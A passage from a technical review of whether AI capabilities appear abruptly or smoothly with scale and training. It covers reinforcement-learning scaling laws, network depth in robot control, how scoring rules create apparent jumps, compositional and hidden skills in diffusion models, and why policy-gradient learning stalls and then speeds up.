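Most video games have no opponent to rate an agent against, so researchers usually report the average reward per episode. *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* (Hilton, Tang and Schulman, 2023) explains why this average need not rise smoothly. In StarPilot, a shooting game, an agent earns 1 point for each enemy it destroys and 10 for reaching the end of the level. It needs some skill at aiming and dodging to average 5 or 10 points, but not much more skill to average 15 or 20.

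They therefore measure reward in units of compute. They train models of different sizes in the same way and define an agent's intrinsic performance as the least compute any of these models needs to reach the same average reward as the agent.

Suppose an agent needs at least 1 unit of compute to average 5 points, 4 units to average 10, 5 units to average 15 and 6 units to average 20. An agent that averages 15 points then has an intrinsic performance of 5, the minimum compute for that score. If it used 10 units, perhaps because its network was too large for that budget, it used twice the compute it needed, and its intrinsic performance is still 5.

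For the most efficient agents, intrinsic performance equals compute by definition. In the example, reward doubles from 10 to 20, while compute and intrinsic performance both rise by half, from 4 to 6. Even if reward jumped from 10 to 20 with almost no extra compute, a plot of intrinsic performance against compute would still be a straight line. The line is smooth because of how the measure is defined, so its smoothness is not evidence about whether skills appear abruptly.

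The relationship between models of different sizes is a real finding. Hilton and colleagues fitted this equation to their learning curves:

*I*^(−β) = (*N*_c/*N*)^(α_N) + (*E*_c/*E*)^(α_E)

Here *I* is intrinsic performance, *N* is the number of parameters and *E* is the number of interactions with the game. The other symbols are constants fitted for each game. The first term on the right shrinks as the network grows, and the second shrinks as the number of interactions increases. With unlimited interactions only the first term remains, and it limits the intrinsic performance that a network of a given size can reach. One such equation described small and large networks alike in StarPilot, two similar games and a one-against-one version of the battle game Dota 2, although the definition of intrinsic performance doesn't guarantee this.

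In two of the games, performance also grew smoothly on an ordinary measure, so the smoothness there does not come only from the use of intrinsic performance. An agent in CoinRun either reaches a coin or fails, and the ratio of failures to successes fell about 2.5-fold in the easy version and about threefold in the hard version for each tenfold increase in intrinsic performance. In Dota 2, a rating similar to Elo also roughly followed the equation, except at higher ratings.

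Even so, the fits leave out the period when an abrupt appearance is most likely. Hilton and colleagues excluded at least about the first 1/64 of training in these games because the equation did not fit it well. For the CoinRun ratio, they also discarded early results from agents that succeeded less than two-thirds of the time, so that fit can't show how agents got from almost never reaching the coin to usually reaching it.

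Intrinsic performance is also of limited use for forecasting. It can help estimate how much experience a network of an untested size needs to reach a reward that other agents have already earned. It can't predict rewards higher than any seen so far, because the training compute needed to reach them hasn't been measured.

### Forecasting agents with up to 100 times the compute

Zheng, Lyle and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to make such predictions in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026). They trained agents on StarPilot and on Craftax, a survival game with a series of dungeon levels. To get an Elo rating without opponents, they had every agent play the same 1,024 versions of the game and counted the agent with the higher reward on each version as the winner.

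Researchers fitted a straight line to the ratings of agents trained with 10^15 to 10^17 arithmetic operations, then tested its predictions for agents trained with 10^18 and 10^19.

| Game | Fitted gain per tenfold compute | Rating at 10 times the compute: predicted, actual | Rating at 100 times: predicted, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarPilot | 241 | 1,152, 1,111 | 1,393, 1,312 |
| Craftax | 224 | 2,043, 2,088 | 2,267, 2,186 |

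Predictions from average reward were much worse. In StarPilot, a line fitted the smaller agents' rewards but predicted those of larger agents poorly, and in Craftax a line did not fit even the smaller agents' rewards. Agents' ratings can therefore change smoothly with size while their average rewards change irregularly.

The Elo predictions were good, but both were about 80 points too high at the largest budget. In Craftax, the last tenfold increase in budget brought only about half the gain that the line implied. Only one budget was that large, so it is unclear whether growth was slowing.

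Agents in Craftax learned to enter the dungeon abruptly as compute increased. At 10^14 operations, agents of every size rarely managed to enter it and progressed mainly by fighting enemies. With three times as much compute, they learned to enter the dungeon and stopped fighting, which earned less reward. The larger of two networks did better before this switch, worse just after it, and better again at 10^15 operations. Zheng and colleagues suggest that swapping one skill for another doesn't require a larger network, so a smaller one benefits from playing more games with the same compute.

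The fitted line for Elo begins at 10^15 operations, after the switch, so this study does not show whether the rating also grew smoothly while the agents were learning to enter the dungeon. Zheng and colleagues conclude from the reversal that there may be no single scaling law for all reinforcement learning environments.

### Deep networks for robot control

The clearest jumps come from simulated robots. Most agents of this kind have networks with two to five layers. In *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025) varied the number of layers, or depth. They compared depths of 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64, and went up to 1,024 on one of the hardest tasks.

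Contrastive reinforcement learning trains an agent to reach whatever goal it is given, without demonstrations or a reward designed for the task. One part of the system, the critic, turns the current situation and a possible action into one list of numbers, and a goal into another. Training brings the two lists closer if the agent went on to reach that goal in the same episode, and pushes them apart if the goal comes from another episode. Closeness then indicates how likely the action is to lead to the goal. The other part, the actor, learns to choose the actions that the critic rates best.

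In each of the ten tasks, either a robot arm moved objects or a four-legged "ant" or a humanoid travelled to a target, sometimes through a maze. The score is the number of time steps, out of 1,000, that the agent spends near the goal. These are the results for six of the tasks.

| Task | Score with 4 layers | Score with 64 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Arm Push Easy | 308 | 762 |
| Ant Hardest Maze | 215 | 387 |
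| Ant Big Maze | 61 | 441 |
| Humanoid | 12.6 | 649 |
| Humanoid U-Maze | 3.2 | 159 |
| Humanoid Big Maze | 0.06 | 59 |

Most of the gain often came at one depth. The score jumped at 8 layers in Ant Big Maze and at 64 in Humanoid U-Maze. Each depth tested was double the last, so these jumps can be located much more precisely than the one in Parti, where the next smaller model was almost seven times smaller. The largest ratios need some caution. In Humanoid Big Maze, the score rose about a thousandfold, but the 64-layer agent still spent only 6% of its time near the goal.

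Agents of different depths also moved differently. On the basic humanoid task, an agent with 4 layers fell over or threw itself towards the target, while one with 16 layers walked upright. In the U-Maze, a 64-layer agent struggled to get around the wall and collapsed. A 256-layer agent folded forward and propelled itself over the wall, or sat on top of it and wriggled across. The score in this maze had already jumped at 64 layers, so a jump in score and a new way of moving can appear at different depths.

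Depth mattered more than parameter count. In three tasks, going from 4 layers to 8 helped more than making each layer eight times wider. The wide network had about 35 million parameters, while a narrow one with 32 layers had about 2 million. Plotting wide and deep networks together against parameter count would therefore have hidden the pattern.

### When depth helps

Depth helped only when the network had residual connections (shortcuts that carry information past groups of layers), layer normalization (which keeps the activations at a steady scale) and a smooth activation function called Swish. Performance was much worse without layer normalization, and replacing Swish with a common alternative also reduced the benefit of depth.

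The learning method mattered just as much. Three standard methods that learn by estimating future reward either gained nothing or got worse with more than four layers. When Wang and colleagues trained contrastive agents on a fixed set of recorded data, extra depth made performance much worse in two of three environments and slightly better in the third.

To find out why new experience mattered, researchers trained a deep and a shallow network on data that a third network collected. When the collector was deep, the deep learner did much better than the shallow one. When the collector had only four layers, both did badly. So a deep network learns more from good data and collects better data. This feedback could turn a modest advantage from depth into a large one, though the experiment did not test whether it causes the jumps.

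Training time may also contribute. Agents of different depths trained for the same number of time steps on each task. In one comparison, a 32-layer network reached a score of 400 sooner than a 16-layer one, and a 4-layer network never reached it. Some shallow networks might improve with longer training, as might the hide-and-seek agents that trained with small batches and never learned ramp defence. Deeper agents also received more compute. In the U-Maze, training took about 3 hours with 4 layers and 134 hours with 1,024.

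Later studies support the benefit of depth but show that the depth needed is not fixed:

- *ANCRe* (2026) repeated the training set-up with 16 and 64 layers and found that standard residual networks make poor use of the added layers. Two depths are too few to locate a jump.
- *Three Steps at a Time* (2026) trained the critic on short sequences of actions instead of single ones. In Ant Hardest Maze, a 2-layer network then did about as well as a 16-layer network with the original method.
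- Nguimatsia Tiofack, Le Hellard and colleagues (2026), in *Survival Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the contrastive method with one that predicts when the agent will reach its goal. With 32 layers, it did two to eight times better than the contrastive agents on long-distance movement tasks.
- Li, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Arrive and Survive*, made falls more likely by reducing friction. Agents trained by the original method often reached the goal and then fell. A corrected method did much better on nine of twelve tasks, with the same depth in the main networks.

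Results from the survival method also depend heavily on how agents are scored. In its simplest form, the method rewards an agent only for reaching the goal quickly, so a humanoid may lunge at the target and fall. On the humanoid task and one arm task, agents with deeper networks spent more time at the goal only after Nguimatsia Tiofack and colleagues changed the training objective to reward staying there.

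Most of these follow-ups use the same simulated tasks and reuse the original network design, so they are not fully independent. They make it less likely that the gains from depth were specific to one training method, but they don't establish that 8 or 64 layers is a general threshold for a task.

### Why the two groups disagree

| Study | What grew | Score | Whether small agents predicted large ones |
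|---|---|---|---|
| Jones, Hex | Compute and board size | Elo | Yes, across board sizes |
| Neumann and Gros, Connect Four and Pentago | Network width and compute | Elo | The trend held until nearly perfect play |
| Neumann and Gros, Checkers and Oware | Network width | Elo | No, the trend reversed |
| Hilton and colleagues, video games | Network size and experience | Intrinsic performance | Only for rewards already seen |
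| Zheng and colleagues, StarPilot and Craftax | Compute | Elo from rewards | Mostly, up to 100 times the compute |
| Wang and colleagues, robot control | Network depth | Time near the goal | Not where shallow agents almost always failed |

The smooth results mostly come from measures that are sensitive to small improvements. A slightly better Hex player wins slightly more games, even if it is still far from perfect. But an agent that gets halfway through a maze scores zero for time near the goal, the same as one that never leaves the start. Some jumps in robot control could therefore be steady progress that has only begun to affect the score, although the switch from falling to walking is a real change in behaviour.

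Using Elo would not necessarily remove those jumps. If two agents score zero in every version of a maze, Zheng and colleagues' method would count every comparison between them as a tie. A better test would record how far each agent gets through the maze, include more network depths between 4 and 64 layers, and train the shallow networks for longer.

The studies also differ in which agents they compare. Jones took the best agent at each level of compute, so smaller networks dropped out of the comparison once larger ones overtook them. Wang and colleagues fixed the training length for each task and compared networks of every depth they trained. A laboratory that adjusts network size as its budget grows is closer to Jones's approach, and may see smoother progress than one that makes a single design deeper.

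## Controlled experiments that create or remove a sudden jump

To find out how much of a sudden jump comes from the score, researchers can score the same network outputs in two ways, or train small image generators on tasks simple enough to test each part of a skill separately.

### Whole phrases and single letters

Suppose an image generator gets each letter right with the same probability, independently of the other letters. "Welcome Friends", the phrase on Parti's kangaroo sign, has 14 letters, so the chance of a correct sign is the accuracy per letter raised to the 14th power.

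| Accuracy per letter | Whole phrase correct |
|---|---|
| 80% | 4% |
| 90% | 23% |
| 95% | 49% |
| 99% | 87% |

A generator that improves steadily from 80% to 99% of letters correct therefore goes from almost never writing the phrase correctly to usually doing so. The gain in letter score looks modest only because the score counts correct letters. The error rate falls from one letter in five to one in a hundred.

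Real mistakes are not independent. In the encoder comparison described earlier, the generator FLUX.1-dev got 77% of characters right and 51% of whole phrases. If its errors were independent, the phrases would have to be only two or three letters long, so its mistakes must be concentrated in some of the phrases. Exact-match scoring, which gives credit only when the whole answer is right, therefore hides less of this generator's progress than you would expect from the table.

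### Ratings and games won

A similar conversion links Elo ratings to results. If *D* is a player's rating minus the opponent's, then

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as half. An agent rated 400 points below its opponent has an expected score of 1/11, or 9%. At equal ratings the figure is 50%, and at 400 points above it is 91%. Another 400 points add only 8 percentage points.

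AlphaZero's results closely match the formula. In the tactical openings that McGrath and colleagues tested, the version trained for 64,000 steps won 82.3% of its games against its predecessor and drew 13.6%. Wins plus half the draws make 89.1%, and solving the formula for *D* gives 400 × log₁₀(0.891/0.109), or 365 points, which is the gain they report. Their other three comparisons agree with the formula to within two points.

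If an agent gains 100 rating points a month, its expected score against a fixed opponent climbs from 9% to 91% in eight months and barely changes before or after. Against an opponent rated 400 points higher, the same climb comes four months later. Someone who tracks results against only one opponent will see a burst of progress whose date depends on which opponent they picked.

### Jumps made by choosing the score

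In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo generalize this reasoning to explain sudden gains. They assume that a language model's loss per token falls steadily as the model grows. The probability that the model gets one token right is exp(−loss), so the probability that it gets all *k* tokens of an answer right is about exp(−*k* × loss). The expected number of wrong tokens, by contrast, is about *k* × (1 − exp(−loss)), which declines smoothly.

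"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether the choice of scoring rule creates sudden jumps, using GPT-3's arithmetic. When the same answers were scored by the number of tokens that needed correcting instead of by exact match, the jump became a smooth improvement. With many more test questions, even the smallest models did better than chance on exact match. On BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models, more than 92% of the claimed jumps appeared under just two scoring rules, exact match and a multiple-choice rule that gives credit only if the model's top choice is correct.

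Exact-match scoring can explain why nobody saw the progress before the jump, but the formula implies that it explains much less of the jump's speed. For accuracy to rise from 10% to 90%, *k* × loss must fall from 2.3 to 0.105, a 22-fold reduction however long the answer is. Longer answers delay the rise, but they don't make it any steeper on a logarithmic size axis. The rise looks more abrupt because the smaller models all sit on the flat part of the curve. By the same formula, GPT-3's rise from 8% to 80% at three-digit addition means that the loss on those answers fell 11-fold while the model grew 13-fold, which is a very fast improvement.

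The three researchers then tried to create jumps. They chose vision because they knew of no sudden gains there, although Google had published Parti's images of signs the year before. They trained three families of small networks at various sizes and scored each family twice.

| Networks and task | Ordinary score | Stricter score |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoders rebuilding small photographs (CIFAR100) | Average squared error | Share of images with an error below 0.003 or 0.004 |
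| Transformers labelling handwritten characters (Omniglot) | Share labelled correctly | Share of sets of three with every label correct |
| Convolutional networks reading handwritten digits (MNIST) | Share read correctly | Share of sets of 6, 8 or 10 with every digit correct |

An autoencoder compresses an image through a narrow middle layer and then reconstructs it. As Schaeffer and colleagues widened that layer, the average reconstruction error fell smoothly. The share of images with an error below a set cutoff stayed near zero and then rose sharply, though it remained below half even for the largest networks. Many images have similar errors, so a small improvement can bring many of them below the cutoff at once.

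In the other two families, the ordinary score rose gradually, while the stricter one stayed low before climbing steeply. The arithmetic is the same as for letters. A network that reads 70% of digits correctly gets ten in a row right only 3% of the time, and one that reads 95% correctly does so 60% of the time. Testing only a few sizes made the jump look even sharper.

These experiments show that a score can create a jump in networks that improve smoothly, but not that it did so in any published case, since the researchers looked for scores and cutoffs that would have this effect. The researchers also worry that some published jumps appeared by chance, because there are so many combinations of task, score and model family. BIG-Bench has at least 220 tasks, with about 40 scores per task and about ten families of models, which makes roughly 90,000 combinations (the paper says a million).

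### When the strict score is the right one

For many purposes, the strict score is what people care about. A shop can't use a sign with one wrong letter, and a robot that falls just before its goal hasn't made its delivery. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that the best score depends on human preferences, and they knew of no study of whether people's judgements have such thresholds. They also say that some jumps may be genuine.

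A developer can forecast when an image generator will produce legible signs by measuring its accuracy on individual letters, which improves first, and then working out what that implies for whole phrases. Measuring phrases directly would require a much larger test, because a generator that gets 1% of phrases right still has a 37% chance of scoring zero on 100 phrases.

A gradual score does not always make a jump disappear. The probability that AlphaZero's policy gives to the move 1. e4 can take any value between 0 and 1, yet AlphaZero's adoption of the move took only 1% of training. In language models, attention patterns determine which earlier words the model draws on at each point. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* reports that copying patterns learned later in training into an earlier checkpoint let that checkpoint do a task it had not yet learned.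 This suggests that the earlier checkpoint lacked one specific component, which a different score would not have supplied.

### Combining shapes, colours and sizes

Getting each letter of a phrase right is the same kind of task, but many skills combine different kinds of tasks. Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, trained diffusion models to draw a single circle or triangle that was red or blue and large or small. The models received three numbers specifying these attributes instead of a written prompt, so they could not fail by misunderstanding language.

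The 5,000 training images covered four of the eight possible combinations of shape, colour and size: the large red circle and the three combinations that differ from it in one attribute. The small blue triangle differed from every training image in at least two attributes. After each pass through the training images, the researchers had the model draw 50 pictures of each combination. Three classifiers estimated the probabilities that the shape, colour and size were right, and the score was the product of the three probabilities.

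By the fourth pass, the model drew roughly the right shapes and sizes, but until about the tenth it had a strong bias towards red, the most common colour in its training data. At around the 20th pass, it began to use blue correctly for combinations one attribute away from the training images. It began to draw the small blue triangle correctly at around the 40th pass, when the score for that combination rose suddenly.

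An average of the three probabilities would have risen much more smoothly. Okawa and colleagues consider that smooth curve deceptive, because a model that draws small red triangles when asked for small blue ones cannot do the task. This is nearly the reverse of Schaeffer's complaint. The two groups agree on the arithmetic but disagree about which curve is misleading.

The researchers defined the score as a product, so their finding is which part kept it low, not the multiplication itself. If the probabilities for shape and size are 95% and the one for colour is 10%, the product is 9% and the average is 67%. When colour also reaches 95%, the product is 86%. Most of the jump in such a case happens because colour improves later than the other two, and somebody measuring colour separately would see it coming.

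To explain the pattern more generally, Okawa and colleagues imagine *n* separate abilities, each with a probability *p* of being learned at any time step and never forgotten. The chance that a model has learned all of them by time *t* is

*P* = (1 − (1 − *p*)^*t*)^*n*.

They describe the curves for larger *n* as much sharper. Setting *p* = 5% in the formula shows in what sense this is true.

| Abilities needed | Steps until *P* reaches 10% | Steps until *P* reaches 90% | Steps in between | Ratio |
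|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 45 | 42 | 15 |
| 3 | 13 | 66 | 53 | 5.1 |
| 10 | 31 | 89 | 58 | 2.9 |

Performance on a task that needs more abilities starts to rise later, and the rise takes slightly more steps. The rise is sharper only relative to the wait before it, or on a logarithmic axis. Needing many abilities can therefore explain a long period of failure, but in this model it doesn't shorten the rise that follows. The model also assumes that the abilities are independent, while in the experiment colour was consistently learned last.

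Thresholds also appeared in the amount of data. The researchers varied the number of training images of a single combination from 0 to 300. About ten images of large blue circles were enough for the model to start learning to change colours, but it learned to change shapes only above a critical number of images of large red triangles. The researchers suggest that developers may be able to keep a generator from learning a harmful concept by removing enough examples to stay below the threshold, rather than every example. This would still be difficult in a dataset of millions if the threshold can be as low as ten images.

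Okawa and colleagues repeated the test on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, using gender, smiling and hair colour. The model again mostly learned combinations further from the training data later. However, it learned one unseen combination before some that it had trained on. Okawa and colleagues attribute this to the larger number of women in the photographs.

### How far the results on combinations extend

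Later experiments suggest that the original task was unusually easy. *When Do Diffusion Models learn to Generate Multiple Objects?* (2026) points out that images of a single object with a few attributes densely cover the possible combinations, while real images do not. The experiments varied how many combinations were missing from training. At every dataset size tested, the models did worse on the missing combinations as more were held out. Giving objects the right attributes was easiest, counting was harder, and placing objects in the right spatial relation was hardest.

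*Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* (2026) tested four shapes in eight colours with 5,000, 10,000 or 15,000 training images. Training on more of the 32 combinations improved performance on unseen combinations more than training on extra images of the same ones. This skill could therefore stay fairly flat as a dataset grows, then rise when a developer adds a more varied source of images, even if the dataset's size hardly changes.

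Learning to combine parts can also be gradual. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) trains diffusion models on artificial data built from nested rules, as letters form words and words form sentences. The models learned the rules one level at a time, starting with the most local. The thesis also predicted that a model's output would become coherent over longer distances as training continued, and confirmed this for models trained on web text and on photographs. A test of the highest level alone might still show a jump, but researchers could track progress through the many levels learned before it.

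### Skills that ordinary prompts do not bring out

All of these measurements assume that a model that fails when prompted cannot do the task. In *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) tested that assumption on an even simpler problem. They trained diffusion models on images of large red, large blue and small red circles, then prompted them for small blue ones.

The researchers first varied how visible each attribute was by changing the contrast between the colours or the difference between the sizes. Models learned the more visible attribute sooner. If size stood out more, a model asked for a small blue circle would for a while draw a small red one, the closest thing it had seen. Later, its output shifted quite suddenly towards a small blue circle.

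They then took checkpoints from five training runs and tried three ways of getting a small blue circle:

- An ordinary prompt gave the numbers for "small" and "blue" as in training.
- An exaggerated prompt pushed the colour numbers further towards blue than the shade they wanted.
- Steering left the prompt alone and added or subtracted the component for an attribute, such as blue, inside the network.

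With ordinary prompts, some runs reached nearly 100% accuracy after about 8,000 training steps and others never did. With steering or exaggerated prompts, all five runs succeeded from about 6,000 steps. Neither method had much success before then, so the methods alone probably did not supply the skill.

Park and colleagues also took the module that converts prompts into internal numbers from a finished model that responded to ordinary prompts, and put it into earlier checkpoints of the same model. Those checkpoints could then draw small blue circles from about the point in training when steering began to work. The later part of training seems mainly to have connected the prompt to a skill the network already had, which helps explain the delay.

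In one test on CelebA, the models saw no women wearing hats during training. Steering could make them generate such images from about 500,000 steps, but even after two million steps an ordinary prompt for a woman wearing a hat still produced mostly women without hats. A developer who tested only with ordinary prompts would have concluded at every checkpoint that the models couldn't generate women wearing hats.

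Imprecise captions widened the gap too. In a version with triangles and circles, the researchers hid the word "red" in half of the captions for red triangles. Exaggerated prompts for a blue triangle then reached 100% accuracy after about 1,000 steps, while ordinary prompts still failed in three of five runs after 2,000. Web captions also leave out a lot, so this setup may be closer to how real generators learn.

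### What steering offers as forewarning

In the runs where ordinary prompts eventually worked, steering revealed the skill about 2,000 steps earlier, after about three-quarters of the training that ordinary prompts needed. Steering therefore gives advance warning of what users will see, and it does this better than most of the internal measures in the game studies because it shows that the network can produce the result, not just that it holds related information.

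Steering began to work suddenly, and neither the loss nor the ordinary accuracy curve showed when, so there was little warning of the skill itself. Park and colleagues contrast this with the gradual internal progress that precedes grokking. They suggest plotting accuracy on one attribute against accuracy on the other, which shows the turn away from copying. Someone has to choose the attributes beforehand, which is easy with two but hard with an open-ended generator.

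Steering also shows that a model may fail a test of a skill it already has. A user who finds a better prompt can then bring out the skill without any more training. Park and colleagues compare this to language models that did badly on many BIG-Bench tasks until researchers prompted them to reason step by step. On a graph of performance against calendar time, finding such a prompt would look like a jump in ability, although the model had not changed.

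There is some evidence of hidden combinations in models not trained for such an experiment. *Test-Time Compositional Generalization in Diffusion Models via Concept Discovery* (2026) extracts concepts from pretrained diffusion models and recombines them during image generation. Its results support the idea that the models already encode combinations missing from their training data. The method covers only new combinations of known parts, and its success does not show when in training the models acquired them.

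### BAGEL and the order of image skills

The synthetic tasks use tiny images and at most a few attributes. ByteDance's BAGEL is a much larger case, a model with 14 billion parameters, of which it uses 7 billion at a time. It answers questions about images, generates new ones and edits existing ones. Deng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging Properties in Unified Multimodal Pretraining*, tested its checkpoints over a training run of about 5.1 trillion tokens, which include pieces of images as well as text.

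"Emerging Properties in Unified Multimodal Pretraining" calls an ability emerging if it is absent early in training and present later. This adapts the definition used by Wei and colleagues, which compares smaller and larger models instead of earlier and later stages of training. For each skill, the paper reports how many training tokens its model, BAGEL, needed to reach 85% of its best score on that skill.

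| Skill | Tokens to reach 85% of best score | Share of the run |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding images | 0.18 trillion | 4% |
| Generating images | 0.68 trillion | 13% |
| Ordinary editing | 2.64 trillion | 52% |
| Editing that requires reasoning | 3.61 trillion | 71% |

An ordinary edit might replace one object in a picture. A reasoning-based edit might ask for a statue surrounded by the national flower of the country that invented sushi, so the model must identify the flower as cherry blossom before drawing it. The order in which these skills appeared fits the idea that a combined skill appears only after its component skills. Another test also fits this idea. The researchers removed the input BAGEL receives from its image-understanding module, which barely affected ordinary editing but lowered the score for reasoning-based editing by 16%.

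As with the hide-and-seek phases, these dates don't show how fast each skill developed. The score for reasoning-based editing tripled from 15 to 45 out of 100 late in training, and Deng and colleagues describe the improvement after 3 trillion tokens as gradual. If most of it came between 3 and 3.61 trillion, it took about an eighth of the run. Their examples look more abrupt. Before 3.5 trillion tokens, BAGEL tended to return the original picture almost unchanged, and afterwards it made sensible edits. It learned to spell "hello" and its own name between 1.5 and 4.5 trillion, long after its pictures had become good.

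Another AI model graded each reasoning-based edit from 0 to 2, which allows partial credit, so the scoring rule is probably not the main cause of the late rise. The training recipe is a more serious problem. The developers report that after 2.5 trillion tokens they doubled the maximum resolution of generated images and raised the share of material that mixes text with several images or video frames from 25% to 45%. This material is the most like an editing task, and both editing skills reached the 85% mark after the switch. Without a second run on an unchanged recipe, nobody can tell how much of the rise came from more training and how much from different data.

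Deng and colleagues report that BAGEL's loss curves gave no clear sign of the new skills. They also made all these measurements with the model's "thinking" mode off. When the finished model wrote out its reasoning before editing, its score on the reasoning-based edits rose from 44.9 to 55.3. Earlier checkpoints may also have had some of this skill, and testing them with thinking on might have revealed it before 3.5 trillion tokens.

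## Theory of why learning from reward stalls and then speeds up

An agent that almost never succeeds gets almost no reward to learn from. When it starts to succeed more often, it learns faster, which makes it succeed even more often. This feedback can produce a long stall and then a rapid rise in the success rate, even in an agent with only one adjustable parameter.

### One skill and one parameter

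Suppose an agent gets a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. Its probability of success, *p*, depends on a parameter θ through the sigmoid, an S-shaped function:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ)).

The slope of this curve is *p*(1 − *p*), which is close to zero when the agent nearly always fails or nearly always succeeds. The average reward equals *p*, so an agent that follows the gradient of average reward changes θ at a rate equal to the slope. Converting that change in θ into a change in *p* multiplies it by the slope again:

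d*p*/d*t* = *p*²(1 − *p*)².

*Ray Interference* (Schaul, Borsa and colleagues, 2019) bases its analysis of learning plateaus on this growth law, under which *p* grows about 640 times as fast when it is at 50% as when it is at 1%.

With a learning rate of one, the time *p* takes to go from one value to another is the change in 1/(1 − *p*) − 1/*p* + 2 ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) between those values.

| Starting probability | Time to reach 10% | Time from 10% to 90% | Rise as a share of the total |
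|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95 | 27 | 22% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 27 | 2.6% |
| 0.01% | 10,000 | 27 | 0.26% |

When the first success is rarer, the wait before performance rises is longer, but the rise itself takes exactly the same amount of training. It looks sharper only relative to the wait before it, as in the model of combined image skills.

The same equation can produce a threshold in model size, because a small difference in starting *p* can become a large one by the end of training. Suppose a laboratory trains every model for 500 time units, and larger models start with a slightly higher *p*. A model that starts at 0.1% ends at about 0.2%, while one that starts at 0.3% passes 90% after about 360 units.

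### What changes during the wait

While *p* is small, the average number of attempts per success, 1/*p*, falls by about one per time unit. An agent that starts with one success in 1,000 attempts will succeed once in 900 attempts after 100 time units, and once in 500 after 500 time units. The logarithm of *p* therefore rises throughout the wait, but mostly near the end. The first tenfold increase in *p* takes about 905 units and the second about 95. Plotting attempts per success is more useful for forecasting than plotting the logarithm, because the line is nearly straight and gets close to zero at about the time of the jump.

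Making that plot requires enough successes to count. At a success rate of 0.1%, 128 attempts have an 88% chance of producing no successes. Running 10,000 attempts would yield about 10 successes at 0.1% and 20 at 0.2%, and chance could account for part of that difference. In simulated games, researchers can run millions of attempts. If they already know a successful sequence of actions, they can also calculate its probability directly from the policy.

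The equation describes the average update, as if each batch were infinitely large, but real agents learn from limited samples. GRPO, a common algorithm for training language models by reinforcement learning, compares the reward for each attempt at a task with the average reward for a group of attempts. If every attempt fails, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from that task. *POPE* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in an experiment with a single hard problem, reward often stayed at zero until the model succeeded once by luck, after which it learned quickly. In such a case, *p* may not change before the first success.

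### How the learning rule affects the wait

Supervised learning, which shows the model the right answer, usually maximizes the logarithm of *p* instead of *p*. This multiplies the gradient by 1/*p*, so rare successes count for more. GRPO falls in between because it divides by the standard deviation of the reward, √(*p*(1 − *p*)). Applying each rule to the one-parameter agent gives these times:

| What the agent follows | From 1% to 10% | From 0.1% to 10% | From 10% to 90% |
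|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward | 95 | 1,000 | 27 |
| Average reward, scaled as in GRPO | 14 | 58 | 11 |
| Logarithm of *p* | 2.5 | 4.8 | 13 |

The rules take steps of different sizes, so times can be compared only within a row. With average reward and a start at 0.1%, the wait is nearly 40 times as long as the rise. With the logarithm, the wait is shorter than the rise. The long stall therefore comes from both how the agent learns and the difficulty of the task.

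An agent that learns from its own attempts cannot follow the logarithm exactly. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes it as a sum:

ln *p* = −[(1 − *p*) + (1 − *p*)²/2 + (1 − *p*)³/3 + …].

Here (1 − *p*)^*k* is the chance that *k* attempts all fail. Ordinary reinforcement learning uses only the first term. The paper's method averages over successful attempts only, and with *N* attempts per task it uses the first *N* terms. At a success rate of 0.1%, 16 attempts multiply the gradient by about 16, while the full logarithm would multiply it by 1,000. The method outperformed GRPO on every model and task in the paper. This is consistent with the theory, but better overall results don't establish that the stall was shorter.

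### Stalling on a fairly good action

With three or more actions, an agent can also stall on an action that works fairly well. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) gives an example in which three actions have rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0.1 and starting probabilities of 1%, 5% and 94%, respectively. The agent initially tries the second-best action five times as often as the best, so it learns to prefer the second-best first. It then takes more than 7,000 updates to leave that action. With the first two probabilities swapped, it is close to the best policy after 100 updates.

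*Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge* (2021) constructs a task with a chain of states in which the agent's preference for the best action in later states falls at first, until learning has progressed far enough in earlier states. This weakens the case for using the logarithm of *p* as an early warning, because someone tracking only that preference would think the agent was getting worse.

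In *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*, Mei and Osband (2026) try to remove the trap by giving more weight to unlikely actions that are better than average, and much less to unlikely actions that are worse. This stops bad actions from reinforcing the trap, and the agent escaped much faster from the same bad start. However, the agent still has to try the good action. Mei and Osband describe the escape time as logarithmic in how much more likely the wrong action is than the best one, but their bound, proved for a limiting version of the method, also divides by the total probability of all actions except the wrong one. If the agent tries anything else only once in 1,000 choices, the bound contains a factor of 1,000.

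### Skills that compete

Ray interference is a stall that can occur when one network learns several skills from data it collects itself. In the simplest example, an agent faces two situations that require different actions. Part of its network is shared, so learning one action makes that action more likely in both situations. If *p* and *q* are the probabilities of success in the two situations, then

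d*p*/d*t* = 2*p*²(1 − *p*)² − *p*(1 − *p*)*q*(1 − *q*).

The first term is the agent's progress on the first skill, and the second term is the damage to that skill from learning the second skill. With *p* at 5% and *q* at 20%, the damage is larger than the progress, so *p* falls while *q* rises. When the agent has nearly mastered the second skill, *q*(1 − *q*) is close to zero and the damage stops. By then *p* is lower than at the start, so the agent takes longer to learn the first skill.

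Schaul and colleagues calculate that if an agent starts with low success on both skills, and all balances between the two are equally likely, it has about a 59% chance of starting where one skill improves at the other's expense. With eight competing skills, agents typically learned about three before the first plateau and then most of the others one at a time. The plateaus grew exponentially longer.

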